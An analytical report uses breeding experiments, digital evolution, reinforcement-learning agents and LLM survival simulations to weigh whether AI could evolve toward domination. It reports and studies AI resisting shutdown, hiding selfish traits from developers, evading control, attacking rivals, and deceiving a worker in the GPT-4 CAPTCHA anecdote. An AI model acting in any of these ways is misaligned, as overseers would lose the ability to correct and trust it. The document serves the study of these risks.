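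They also varied the amount of colicin, using small doses of a drug that damages DNA. The producers' advantage over the cheats was greatest at an intermediate level of colicin. Above that level the advantage shrank, but producer colonies still grew larger as they made more toxin, so the burden of making it cannot explain the decline. The larger clearings took in more cheats and left each of them more food. Cells that make no siderophore can exploit those made by others in a similar way if they have the right receptor.

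## Selection by human breeders

Domesticated animals and crops offer a partial test of the claim that domination arises only by natural selection, because people decide which of them reproduce and mostly want them to be docile. Scholars who write about AI and evolution disagree over how much this kind of selection protects against domination.

### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI is subject to natural selection. He starts with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The conditions do not mention genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet them. The systems differ in their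 goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones or imitate their rivals, and customers adopt some far more than others. A system doesn't have to copy itself, because companies copy the successful ones.

The conditions show only that AI systems will evolve. To argue that they will become selfish, Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and one so involved in its owner's daily work that switching it off would be disruptive. Owners will switch off the easy one more often, so the other kind will become more common even if nobody prefers it. Similarly, an agent that must avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it. A company that uses the less scrupulous agent will sometimes earn more, and its competitors may have to follow. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others,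 with or without intent, so like control-seeking it doesn't require a motive.

Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks expects that its usual causes would not lead AIs to cooperate with people. Animals return favours to partners that have something to offer, and people may have little to offer a much more capable AI. Kin selection would favour AIs that help other AIs, because AIs resemble each other more than they resemble people. Group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups, tends to produce kindness within a group and hostility towards outsiders.

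People choose which AIs to build and use, but Hendrycks argues in an appendix that competition often determines what they choose. A company that keeps whichever system helps it survive in the market makes the same choice natural selection would have made, and one that insists on a safer but weaker system may lose to its rivals.

### Domestication as a closer comparison

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring are close but imperfect copies of their parents, small changes have small effects on success, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. AI development differs in several ways. Developers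 make large redesigns instead of small random changes, and they borrow ideas from many sources, so lines of descent become tangled.

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they try it, and people decide which results to keep. Lewontin's conditions also cover selection by people, because they do not specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". They say Hendrycks uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AI will evolve, but relies on a narrower one, in which no intelligent agent directs the process, to predict that it will be selfish.

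They prefer to compare AI with domesticated animals, using the standard biological test of domestication, which is whether people control reproduction. AI is thoroughly domesticated by that test, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself. Many dog breeds descend from animals that people chose for obedience and low aggression. Dogs that attacked people were often killed or never bred. This selection was as severe as selection in the wild, but it favoured unselfish animals.

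Some people have also bred dogs to fight, so domestication does not guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about AI that an army selects for its ability to kill. In their view, the outcome depends on what the breeder wants.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that an AI that understood how people were selecting it could hide its selfish traits until it was safe to show them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, which is what the evolutionary argument is supposed to explain. For selection to produce selfishness gradually, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

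### Competition that made flying safer

Boudry and Friederich also dispute that a competitive market must select for danger. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers want safe flights, regulators set standards, and courts make careless companies pay damages. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, costly settlements over the airline's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

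These are good counterexamples to the claim that competition always erodes safety. But plane crashes are public and investigators can usually establish their cause, so airlines lose business over faults once they become visible. Market pressure would do less about faults that stayed hidden until customers depended on the product, as in Hendrycks's example of the AI that is hard to switch off.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two ways in which AI may be harder to regulate. It has far more uses than a reactor, so it can go wrong in more ways, and its designers often cannot explain how it produces its results. They reply that breeders have always worked in similar ignorance, since people improved crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes. They also mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. A well-known example is the Lenape potato, which American breeders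 released in the 1960s because it made excellent crisps. Growers had to abandon it when chemists found high levels of natural toxins in it. The breeders had selected for crisp quality, which did not screen out the toxins.

### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich say this reply holds only while humans control the selection. Animals that escape human control and choose their own mates "go feral", and natural selection takes over again. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision, varied and competed for computing power would be in the same position. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such systems could come to seek dominance, resist being switched off and pose a grave danger.

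A domesticated population can regain its independence, as rice has. Cultivated rice keeps its ripe grain on the plant, which makes it easy to harvest but leaves it dependent on people to sow the next crop. Genetic studies show that weedy rice, a serious pest in rice fields, has descended from cultivated rice several times. Weedy rice drops its seeds before the harvest and so sows itself. Thousands of years of breeding did not prevent this, although the weed kept many features of the crop. A feral AI would probably also keep some of its earlier training, but that would help only if selection did not work against the traits people had trained.

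Boudry and Friederich think that an AI outside human control could redesign itself and so direct its own evolution rather than evolve blindly, perhaps with more foresight than people have. They conclude that natural selection would not be the main concern in that case. This is a fair defence of their argument about evolution, but it is otherwise not very reassuring, because people would no longer be doing the selecting.

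### The dispute in 2026

In April 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, which accepts much of this framework but reaches a more worrying conclusion. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think AI could move from the first to the second, and that even breeders can lose control.

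*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, objects to the comparison with farm animals mainly because of the traits under selection. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep in a field, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which the article explains could reduce the gap in intelligence that lets people stay in charge. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, responds that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. The example supports his claim that ability alone does not create a wish to escape, but it is weak evidence about controllability, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while developers are giving newer systems access to files, money and other computers.

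Müller and colleagues also point out that many parties select AI systems. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use the model may select for holding people's attention or getting past filters, and adversaries may select for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without central control, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will develop in the same direction. He treats breeding AI for such purposes as human wrongdoing, like designing cigarettes to be addictive. This places the blame on people, but a system selected for evading filters will still evade them.

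Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) argued that developers can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. If people then use the system a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that judging by behaviour carries some risk, but says that breeders have always selected animals this way.

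The two sides disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone wants it to. He does not expect a catastrophe, because defenders have kept computer viruses in check for decades and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites calls for caution, because a parasite such as the Cape honeybee clone can do great damage without wiping out its host. Boudry also mentions that early humans helped exterminate many large animals, though he thinks feral AIs would face competition from obedient ones.

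Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcome the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators cannot use it until someone defines measurable thresholds. Breeding experiments can't supply those thresholds, but they show what happens to a population when people choose which animals reproduce. The exchange mostly illustrates this with short examples.

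### Breeding foxes for tameness

The best-known experiment supports Boudry and Friederich. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness at a research farm in Siberia, and Lyudmila Trut ran the work for decades. They started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, where most foxes feared people or tried to bite them.

Experimenters tested the fox pups repeatedly as they grew up, offering each one food while trying to stroke and handle it. They gave each fox a final score at seven or eight months and allowed only the tamest to breed, usually 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes, and they limited the animals' contact with people, so that differences in behaviour would mostly reflect inheritance. They also kept an unselected population for comparison and later bred a separate line for aggression towards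 people.

By the sixth generation, some pups whined for attention and sniffed and licked the experimenters. In *Early Canid Domestication* (1999), Trut called these foxes the "domesticated elite" and reported how common they became.

| Generation | Share of pups in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

The aggressive line changed in the opposite direction from the tame line. When the researchers transferred embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, the pups behaved like their genetic parents, so it is unlikely that they had simply learned their behavior from the female that raised them.

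Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches. Belyaev had not selected for these traits, and many biologists came to regard them as by-products of selection for tameness. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and three colleagues challenged this account in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the founding foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, and found evidence that some of the supposed by-products already existed there. They also argued that published data did not show how common most of these traits became. Trut and two colleagues objected that the Canadian foxes had been very different from theirs.

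The criticism makes it harder to claim that the experiment turned wild animals into tame ones within a few decades, since earlier fox farmers may already have partly tamed them. The result for behaviour still stands, because the tame and aggressive lines came from similar farm stock and ended up behaving in opposite ways towards people. The experiment also answers part of the objection by Müller and colleagues, because Belyaev selected for ease of control itself.

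Belyaev succeeded partly because his test closely matched his aim. He wanted foxes that were friendly when a person reached out to them, and he tested their behavior in that situation. He did not score how the foxes treated one another.

Evidence from dogs fits with the idea that selection for deference to people need not make animals more tolerant of each other. In *Testing the Myth* (2015), Friederike Range, Caroline Ritter and Zsófia Virányi compared how captive wolves and dogs, which people had raised in similar ways, shared food with members of their own pack. When two dogs had access to the same food, the higher-ranking one usually kept it to itself and the other did not challenge it. Lower-ranking wolves got a larger share than lower-ranking dogs did. The study compared a small number of captive animals.

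### Hens that harm their cage-mates

Poultry breeders who want more eggs can count each hen's eggs and breed from the best layers. This works well if a hen's output depends only on her own qualities. But hens that share a cage compete for food and space, and some peck others until they bleed or die. A hen can therefore rank high partly because she reduces her neighbours' output.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can work against the breeder. Suppose nine peaceful hens in a cage each lay 200 eggs a year. If one of them pecked the others, she would get more food and lay 20 more eggs, but each of her eight companions would lay 15 fewer.

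| Peckers in the cage | Eggs from each pecker | Eggs from each peaceful hen | Total for the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 220 | 185 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 175 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 9 | 100 | – | 900 |

In every mixed cage, the hens that peck others lay more eggs than the peaceful hens, so a breeder who picks the best layer in each cage picks a hen that pecks. If that hen's daughters inherit the habit, the cages fill with pecking hens and egg production falls by half, even though the breeder selected for eggs each time.

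If pecking gains a hen *b* eggs and costs each of her companions *d* eggs, then in a cage of *n* hens she outlays a peaceful companion by *b* + *d*, which is 35 eggs here. The effect on the cage as a whole is

*b* − (*n* − 1)*d*,

which is 20 − 8 × 15, a loss of 100 eggs. A breeder who compares hens within a cage favours pecking whenever the first figure is positive. A breeder who compares whole cages favours it only when the second is positive. Hawks spread at the expense of doves for a similar reason.

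William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, selected whole cages of hens in an experiment he described in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). He housed the daughters of each father together, with their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family as a group. The results changed within a few generations.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
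| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Mortality in the fourth was about the same as among unselected hens kept alone, which had no companions to injure them. Surviving hens also laid more often, at 68 eggs per 100 days instead of 52, but most of the increase in total eggs came from more hens staying alive.

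Muir's 1996 experiment compared the group-selected line with unselected hens, although popular accounts often say that he bred the best individuals in one line and hens from the best cages in another. The unselected hens lived alone, so differences in conditions between years could also explain some of the improvement. James Craig and Muir later used cages of 12 hens to compare the group-selected line with a commercial line that breeders had selected mainly for individual performance. About 20% of the group-selected hens died, compared with nearly 90% of the commercial ones. However, the two lines had different ancestors, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of the breeding method either.

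*Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs* (2005) describes a later experiment in which Muir selected two lines of Japanese quail for body weight over 23 rounds of breeding. For the first line, he considered only how a bird's genes affected its own weight. For the second, he also considered how they affected the weight of its pen-mates. The second line became heavier, but the first did not, and more of the first line's birds died as the experiment went on.

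Biologists can describe the hen result as group selection or as kin selection, because the hens in each cage were sisters or half-sisters. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for pecking does badly when the victims are likely to carry it too. Housing relatives together also made the cages differ more from one another, which gave Muir more variation to select on.

Muir's selection of cages also differs from the group selection that Hendrycks expects to make AIs hostile to outsiders. Hens could not gain by harming those in other cages, because hens in different cages never competed for food and the breeder only compared the cages' records. Group selection need not make groups hostile to each other if their success does not depend on defeating one another.

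### Weeds that came to look like crops

Farmers have also selected plants they wanted to get rid of. The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov noticed in the early twentieth century that some weeds resemble the crops they grow among. People who weed by hand pull up the plants they recognise as weeds, so the weeds most like the crop survive to set seed. Vavilov thought rye had begun as a weed in wheat and barley fields and become so similar to those crops that people eventually grew it as a crop too.

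Barnyard grass is one of the worst weeds in rice fields. Its ordinary form spreads its stems outwards, but a form common in rice paddies grows upright, and its seedlings are hard to tell from young rice. In *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry* (2019), Chu-Yu Ye and colleagues compared the two forms in plants from China's Yangtze basin and sequenced the genomes of more than 300 of them.

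They estimated that the rice-like form split from the ordinary one about 1,000 years ago. It had lost much of its genetic diversity, as one would expect if only a small part of the population had survived to found it. The genome regions with signs of selection contained 87 genes related to plant shape. One was *LAZY1*, which helps control stem angle and is also known from rice.

Genomic evidence of selection doesn't identify what caused it. Upright growth might also have helped the grass reach the light in a dense crop. Weeding remains the better explanation, because the resemblance is strongest at the seedling stage, when farmers do much of their weeding.

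Weeding can change a population quickly. Suppose that 1% of the barnyard grass in a paddy looks like rice, and that farmers remove 90% of the ordinary plants but only 30% of the lookalikes. A lookalike is then seven times as likely to survive as an ordinary plant. If the seedlings resemble their parents, lookalikes will make up about 7% of the weeds after one season, 33% after two and 78% after three. If the farmers instead remove 99% of the ordinary plants, but still only 30% of the lookalikes, fewer weeds remain at first, but they are much harder to find because 41% of them are lookalikes after a single season.

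Barnyard grass therefore weakens one part of Boudry and Friederich's reply. They saw no compelling reason to expect deceptive traits to build up over many generations without the designers selecting against them. Rice farmers did select against the weed, and that selection made it harder to recognise. The grass needed no intentions or prior selfishness to become deceptive in this sense. Unlike the developers of domesticated AI, farmers never controlled the grass's reproduction and could only try to prevent it. The comparison fits best where developers try to remove an unwanted trait but can detect only some of the systems that have it.

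### What a breeder's foresight covers

Boudry and Friederich compare AI with dogs and crops, but it is this report that applies the fox, hen and barnyard grass results to AI. The fox results show that people can breed reliably for a disposition they can test directly. The hen results show that selecting for a useful result can also favour harm to others if breeders do not record that harm. In the rice fields, weeding by appearance favoured barnyard grass that resembled rice.

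Foresight helps a breeder choose a better measure, as Muir did when he compared cages instead of hens, but a breeder still cannot select on traits he has not measured or noticed. Developers and customers likewise can select AI systems only on what they observe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies training towards a set objective as the most obvious selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. If an objective rewards each AI agent for its own output, it could favour agents that take resources from other agents or from people, much as selecting hens by their individual egg counts favours those that peck others.

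*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in language models. Each population had 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems. The agents used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent ran out of money, an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced its own. In a market that charged agents for the length of their answers but did not penalise mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. In a market that fined them for mistakes, it rose to 94%. The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. Longer working tends to produce better answers, so selection for short answers also reduced accuracy. The experiment shows that selection can change a trait that the market did not price, although the change was a loss of accuracy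 and not a gain in control.

Stricter penalties do not always solve the problem. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which AI systems either spend some of their resources on helping people or use everything to multiply. If people identify the helpful systems accurately and restore them first after a failure, selection can favour helpfulness even though it slows the systems' growth. When people judge less accurately, weak penalties fail to curb systems that only multiply, while very strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply or that evade control. Similarly, in the weeding example, a more thorough search for recognisable weeds made the lookalikes spread faster.

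In the same model, helpful behaviour that people established through control can erode once the control ends, unless people keep rewarding it. This agrees with Boudry and Friederich's warning about feral AI, and suggests that a long period of good behaviour under human selection would not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody knows how closely real AI systems will fit them.

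The breeding evidence only partly supports the claim that domination needs natural selection. Selection by people can produce animals that are less aggressive and easier to control, and AI developers have more control over their systems than any fox breeder had over foxes. But selection by people does not guarantee a harmless result. The hens' pecking was not always domination as defined earlier, because injuring a cage-mate does not necessarily give a hen lasting control over her, and the hens were never trying to control the farmer. Breeders also did not create pecking from nothing, since they could build on the beaks, hunger and rivals that natural selection had already given hens' wild ancestors.

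## Evolved programs and trained AI agents

Computer programs have no wild ancestors, unlike hens and barnyard grass, so they are a better test of claim (c), that domination arises only by natural selection. But people can pass human motives on to a program, most obviously by training it on human writing, so it matters how much human material went into each system. Programs that copy themselves contain very little human material, agents that learn from a game score need no human examples, and language models learn mainly from text that people wrote.

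### Parasites in a computer's memory

In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes the first program, which Ray wrote himself. It had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. He placed one copy in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Once about 375 programs had filled most of the memory, the system began deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Random changes to the code made the programs vary.

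The ancestor calculated its length by finding a marker at its beginning and another at its end. It then reserved a free block of that length and called a copying routine, located after its own marker in the second half of the program. Any program could run another's code but not overwrite it.

A single mutation could therefore produce a parasite. The copying routine's marker was the pattern 1100 and the end marker was 1110, so changing one digit made them identical. A program with this mutation identified the start of its copying routine as its own end, so it calculated its length as 45 instructions and passed on only the first 45.

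The offspring had no copying routine. When one of them tried to call one, the search for the marker continued into the surrounding memory, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions. If a complete program lay within that range, the short program used that program's routine to copy itself. With only 45 instructions to copy, it had an advantage over its hosts where conditions favoured small programs. But like the obligate raiding ants, these parasites depended on their hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no routine within reach and died off, and the hosts recovered.

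Longer runs produced defences and new kinds of exploitation.

| Instructions | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 80 | Copied itself (Ray's ancestor) |
| 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Copied itself and resisted the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Exploited the resistant programs |
| 80, of which 19 had changed | Took over the processors of parasites |
| 61 | Copied itself only when next to a similar program |
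| 27 | Exploited groups of the 61-instruction programs |

The programs that took over parasites, which Ray called hyper-parasites, come closest to domination as defined earlier. Every program had its own simulated processor, which stored the location and length of the code to copy. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite's code kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced the stored location and length with its own. From then on, the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. This control was lasting, but a program of 80 instructions is too short to contain a wish to rule.

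Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The surviving programs were close relatives, and programs that relied on their neighbours then spread. The 27-instruction programs sat between two of these neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to the other.

Ray had not designed any of this, and he told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* that the variety had surprised him. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times faster than the ancestor. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories from researchers, presents Tierra's parasites as an example of digital evolution producing the same results as biology.

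Tierra is further evidence against claim (b), that domination comes from the psychology of humans or other social mammals. It does not refute claim (c), because its programs evolved by natural selection, though inside a computer. Ray himself wrote Tierra's first self-copying program and set the rule that let programs run each other's code.

### Copying that starts from random code

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started without an ancestor, using 524,288 programs that were each made of 32 random bytes. When two programs met, the system joined them into one stretch of memory, ran the code and split the result in half. There was no command for reproduction, so a program spread only if its code happened to copy itself over its partner. Programs that did this arose from random changes and took over.

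The researchers also rewarded programs that correctly calculated a polynomial, such as a quadratic, by making them much more likely to enter an encounter. Even so, the number of tasks solved fell when the first copiers spread, because those copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying and overwrote programs that could do the calculation. The number recovered when a more compact copier, which had room for the task, replaced them. When Cicala and colleagues removed the instruction that made compact copying easy, a different copier still evolved, but it took longer.

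In this system, rewarding programs for usefulness did not protect the useful ones from those that only multiplied. Boudry and Friederich's feral AI would face similar pressures, but their domesticated AI would not.

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, added a limited supply of energy and an instruction called STEAL. Each program received 24 units of energy per round and spent one unit on every instruction. STEAL took energy from the partner but delivered only 80% of it. Suppose that a program spends 11 units on copying itself and that a theft takes 10 units. Its energy then changes as follows:

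| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 24 − 11 − 10 = 3 |
| Program steals | 24 − 11 + 8 = 21 | 24 − 11 + 8 − 10 = 11 |

Stealing yields more energy whatever the partner does, but it stayed rare in every version with equal energy supplies, even when partners met at random and could not remember each other.

The table omits effects beyond a single encounter. Each theft destroyed energy, so pairs that stole ran more slowly, and harmful mutations had more time to ruin their code before the programs copied it. Programs that did not steal could save energy for later encounters. In a pair, the program with more energy ran faster. If it had 60 units and its partner had 20, it executed about three quarters of the instructions and could overwrite a thief before the thief finished.

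Jha and colleagues ran a test without mutations to check whether constant mutation had been breaking the thieves' code. Programs that stole were still a minority, and they did worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16.

Cape honeybee clones can move on after destroying a hive, but a program that drained its partner also slowed the encounter in which it had to reproduce. The researchers left out lossless theft, which would have removed this limit because it destroys no energy. Programs that did not steal still harmed others by overwriting them to reproduce.

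### Apples and a beam

Learning by reward, unlike natural selection, does not require reproduction. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. The agents moved around a grid and earned one point for every apple they collected. Apples grew back after a set time. Each agent could also fire a beam at the other. Hits earned no points, but two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while.

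Each agent was a small neural network that started with no knowledge of the game and learned by trial and error. The network estimated a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After a step that brought reward *r* and led to a new situation *s*′, training adjusted the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

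Here *α* sets the speed of learning, the maximum is the value of the best next action *a*′, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Firing the beam earns no immediate reward. But if an agent collects more apples while its rival is away, the estimated value of being alone rises, and the adjustment credits part of that value to the shot that removed the rival.

After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam often where apples grew back slowly and less where apples were plentiful. They also used it more when a hit removed the rival for longer. Where apples were very abundant, an agent could not collect them all even when alone, so it gained nothing by removing its rival.

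Agents that gave more weight to the future were more aggressive when apples were less abundant. With *γ* = 0.99, the usual setting in the experiment, an apple 25 steps away counts for 78% of its value. With *γ* = 0.9, it would count for only 7%, so the delayed benefit of a hit would carry little weight.

Leibo and colleagues also compared two sizes of network and found that the larger one used the beam more. They attribute this to aiming at a moving rival being harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, in which two "wolves" earned more reward by catching prey together, larger networks cooperated more because coordination was the harder skill. The larger networks were therefore better at learning whichever difficult behaviour was rewarded, rather than more aggressive in general. This supports Pinker's view that intelligence does not come with a wish to dominate, but not his conclusion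 that machines are safe from it.

These agents are much stronger evidence against claim (c) than Tierra is. They did not reproduce or evolve as a population, and they did not learn from human data. Their score counted only apples, but training produced control-seeking wherever removing a rival led to more apples. In the learning models of animal rank, by contrast, aggression was rewarding in itself.

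The control did not last, because the other agent soon returned and could fire back. When both were aggressive, they took turns removing each other and collecting apples alone. The agents sought control but seldom achieved domination. The experiment shows that a score unrelated to survival can produce control-seeking. Because the researchers supplied the beam and a rival for the same apples, it does not show how often useful work has the same structure as the game.

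Researchers still use the design. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has language models write the strategies for a version of Gathering, and notes that agents can monopolise the apples by attacking, but that attacking wastes time and so lowers the total collected. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), language models control five agents directly. Under the rules they are given, a "zap" sends a rival away for 12 steps and earns no points. Such agents begin with knowledge that the 2017 networks lacked, because language models are trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about competition and revenge.

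### Language models in a world without food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models in a simulated world to see whether they would act to survive. Agents used two units of energy to move on a 30-by-30 grid and one to stand still. An agent that found food gained 50 units, and one that ran out of energy died. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt (the model's written instructions) explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

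When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. In another test, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. In some trials they added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north but warned that the route crossed poison that would soon kill any agent that stepped on it.

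| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" sentence added | Trials in which the agent followed the order despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 33% |
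| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

When there was a safe route to the treasure, every model except GPT-4o-mini always followed the order. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gave the models survival instincts, because people's writing about decisions and resources contains a lot of reasoning shaped by evolution.

The evidence for an instinct is weak. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's fall from five attacks to one could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives *p* ≈ 0.08). A general survival instinct should also have affected both tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials and always walked into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked but usually avoided the poison. GPT-4.1 never attacked either,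 so aggression did not simply increase with capability, contrary to the paper's suggestion.

Role-play is a plausible explanation for the attacks. The prompt told each agent that it could "die" and could "kill" others, listed its parent and descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". A model that continues such a text fittingly will produce a character struggling to live. The researchers tried milder words than "kill" and found similar behaviour, but they kept the rest of the story. They interpret the effect of the "game" sentence on GPT-4o as a sign that its aggression was genuine without that sentence, but a model that adapts its role to the prompt could produce the same result.

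In the poison test, an agent that dies on the way cannot collect the treasure, so turning back could reflect either a wish to live or a judgement that the order was impossible to carry out. The judgement explanation is reasonable, because the models that always went ahead got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route.

The experiment also did not vary the text the models were trained on, so it cannot establish that human writing caused the behaviour. All eight had been trained on vast amounts of it, yet some attacked while others shared. Part of the difference probably comes from later training, in which developers reward some responses over others. Human writing may supply many possible motives without determining which ones a model acts on.

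### The comparison with ape-language research

The most thorough criticism of such experiments comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangerous behaviour. Its paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

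A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she saw a swan she signed "water bird". Many researchers took this as the beginning of language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to beg repeatedly for an orange. Terrace's results ended most of the funding for the field.

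Summerfield and colleagues find four of the same faults in research on scheming. This research relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that implies the models have beliefs and desires. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a test meant to keep out bots and told the worker that it was blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested the hiring service and operated the web browser for the model.

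Summerfield and colleagues' best argument concerns conflicting instructions. In many experiments, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then give it information that conflicts with that goal, such as an order to shut down. The model sometimes follows one and sometimes the other. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. It might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. An experiment needs a harmless comparison like this to show that the threat of shutdown itself affects the model's behavior.

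They also compare a language model to an actor. Playing a tyrant convincingly doesn't show that an actor wants to lock up dissidents. This is a fair objection to claims about what a model wants, but it is less reassuring about what a model will do. An actor on stage doesn't actually imprison anyone, whereas a model whose actions affect real files and computers can cause harm while playing a part.

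On what models learn from human text, Summerfield and colleagues are closer to Masumori and Ikegami than to Heylighen, who holds that language models lack drives. They point out that people devise all sorts of schemes to deceive others and gain power, and models could learn these from the training data and apply them elsewhere. They argue that the experiments had not established that AI already schemed, but they do not deny that it may come to do so.

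### Replies to the criticism

Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with apes has a weakness, because language models are improving from year to year and chimpanzees were not. Terrace's negative result therefore remained informative, but a negative result for a 2025 language model is weak evidence about its successors.

A second reply is that a capacity for scheming is dangerous even in a model that schemes only when told to. Summerfield and colleagues consider this less dangerous, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. That works when a careful user gives complete instructions, but some users will want to cause harm, and most instructions leave something out. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that many experiments show what models can do when prompted rather than what they tend to do, and that the scenarios are often unrealistic. It still treats the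 behaviour as concerning enough to look for similar incidents outside the laboratory.

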